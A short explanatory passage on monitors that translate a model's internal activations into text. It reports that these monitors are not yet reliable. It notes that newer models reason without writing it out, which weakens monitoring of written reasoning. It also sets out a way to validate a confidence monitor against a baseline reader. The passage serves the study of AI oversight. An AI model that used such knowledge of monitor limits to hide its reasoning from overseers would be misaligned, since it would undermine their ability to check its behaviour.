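Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. One reason to use these monitors is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

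These monitors are separate tools that observe a model, so even a perfect one wouldn't show that the model monitors itself. They also don't have to meet the strict standard. They can rely on a cue, as long as developers know how often it fails. For a confidence monitor, developers could measure the failure rate on answers that the model endorses, as they would for a probe. They should use questions that the translator can't answer on its own, and compare the monitor with a reader that has only the question and answer. If the monitor separated right answers from wrong ones better than the reader did, its advantage would have to come from the hidden states.
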